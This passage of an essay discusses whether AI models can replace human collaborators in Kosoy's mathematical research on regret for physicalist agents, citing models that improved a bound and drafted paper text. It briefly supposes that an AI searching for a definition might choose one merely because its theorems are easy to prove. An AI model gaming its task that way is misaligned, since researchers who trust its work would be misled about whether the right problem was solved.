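Lean can't record why Kosoy wanted a definition, but she could add her reasons in comments next to the formal text, along with the alternatives she rejected.

### Whether AI can replace collaborators

Kosoy already uses AI as a kind of collaborator. Kosoy and Pathak describe a few months of research that included many brainstorming sessions with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and later GPT 6. The two researchers mostly proved that several variants of their problem are too hard for any efficient algorithm, assuming a standard conjecture about computation. They also found an efficient learner whose regret over T rounds is at most about T^(2/3). GPT 6 Astra, given their accumulated notes, improved this bound to about √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

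The first learner repeats an action for a fixed number of rounds before it reconsiders. The improved learner scores each action, including a penalty for surprising outcomes, and moves on as soon as the penalty gets too large. The improvement required this new score, which the disclosure suggests the model invented. The definition is small, but a human collaborator who came up with it would have earned authorship.

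For her third sequence paper, Kosoy created the core mathematics with minimal help from AI and wrote the introduction herself. AI systems, mainly Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then wrote most of the remaining text from her notes and filled in some technical details. She reviewed all of it and took responsibility for its correctness. The AI systems' role was close to Appel's in 2020, when he typed up the series and completed proof sketches for ideas that were mostly Kosoy's.

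AI can therefore already do much of the work that the agenda once needed a second mathematician to do. But GPT 6 Astra was working on a precisely stated problem. Regret was already defined, so anyone who knew the field could see that a √T bound was better than a T^(2/3) bound.

The main open problems in physicalism include defining a suitable regret for a physicalist agent, and no proof checker can verify that a proposed definition is the right one. An AI looking for a definition that leads to theorems could easily choose one because its theorems are easy to prove. A researcher without Kosoy's experience might then accept it because the proofs were correct.

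Someone more optimistic could reply that definitions have to pass tests too. A good definition of regret for physicalist agents should agree with ordinary regret in simple cases, and some interesting class of hypotheses should be learnable under it. It should also not reward an agent for torturing someone to get a child an ice cream. Once a person writes down such requirements, an AI can propose many definitions and look for a proof or a counterexample for each. Kosoy's three requirements for a sequence predictor are already precise enough for such a search.

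This would make a successor's job easier, but someone would still have to think of the requirements, which is the hardest part. Matolcsi's hot stove example was valuable because he noticed a kind of failure that the definition of regret did not rule out. Current models may be able to invent such cases, but neither of Kosoy's disclosures describes a model doing so. Kosoy and Pathak don't say whether the brainstorming sessions influenced their choice of problem. There is strong evidence that AI can prove things for this agenda, but only weak evidence that AI can direct it. The models are improving quickly, so that could change within a year or two.

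AI may make the agenda more dependent on Kosoy in the meantime. She was an author of one paper in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026, three of which she wrote alone. Funding and her doctoral work may explain part of the increase, but someone who can get proofs and drafts from a model has less need to spend months training a colleague. Each paper then adds to what only she fully understands. But a model can't fill in a proof from ideas she hasn't written down, so she has to write better notes than she would need for herself, and a human successor could use them too.
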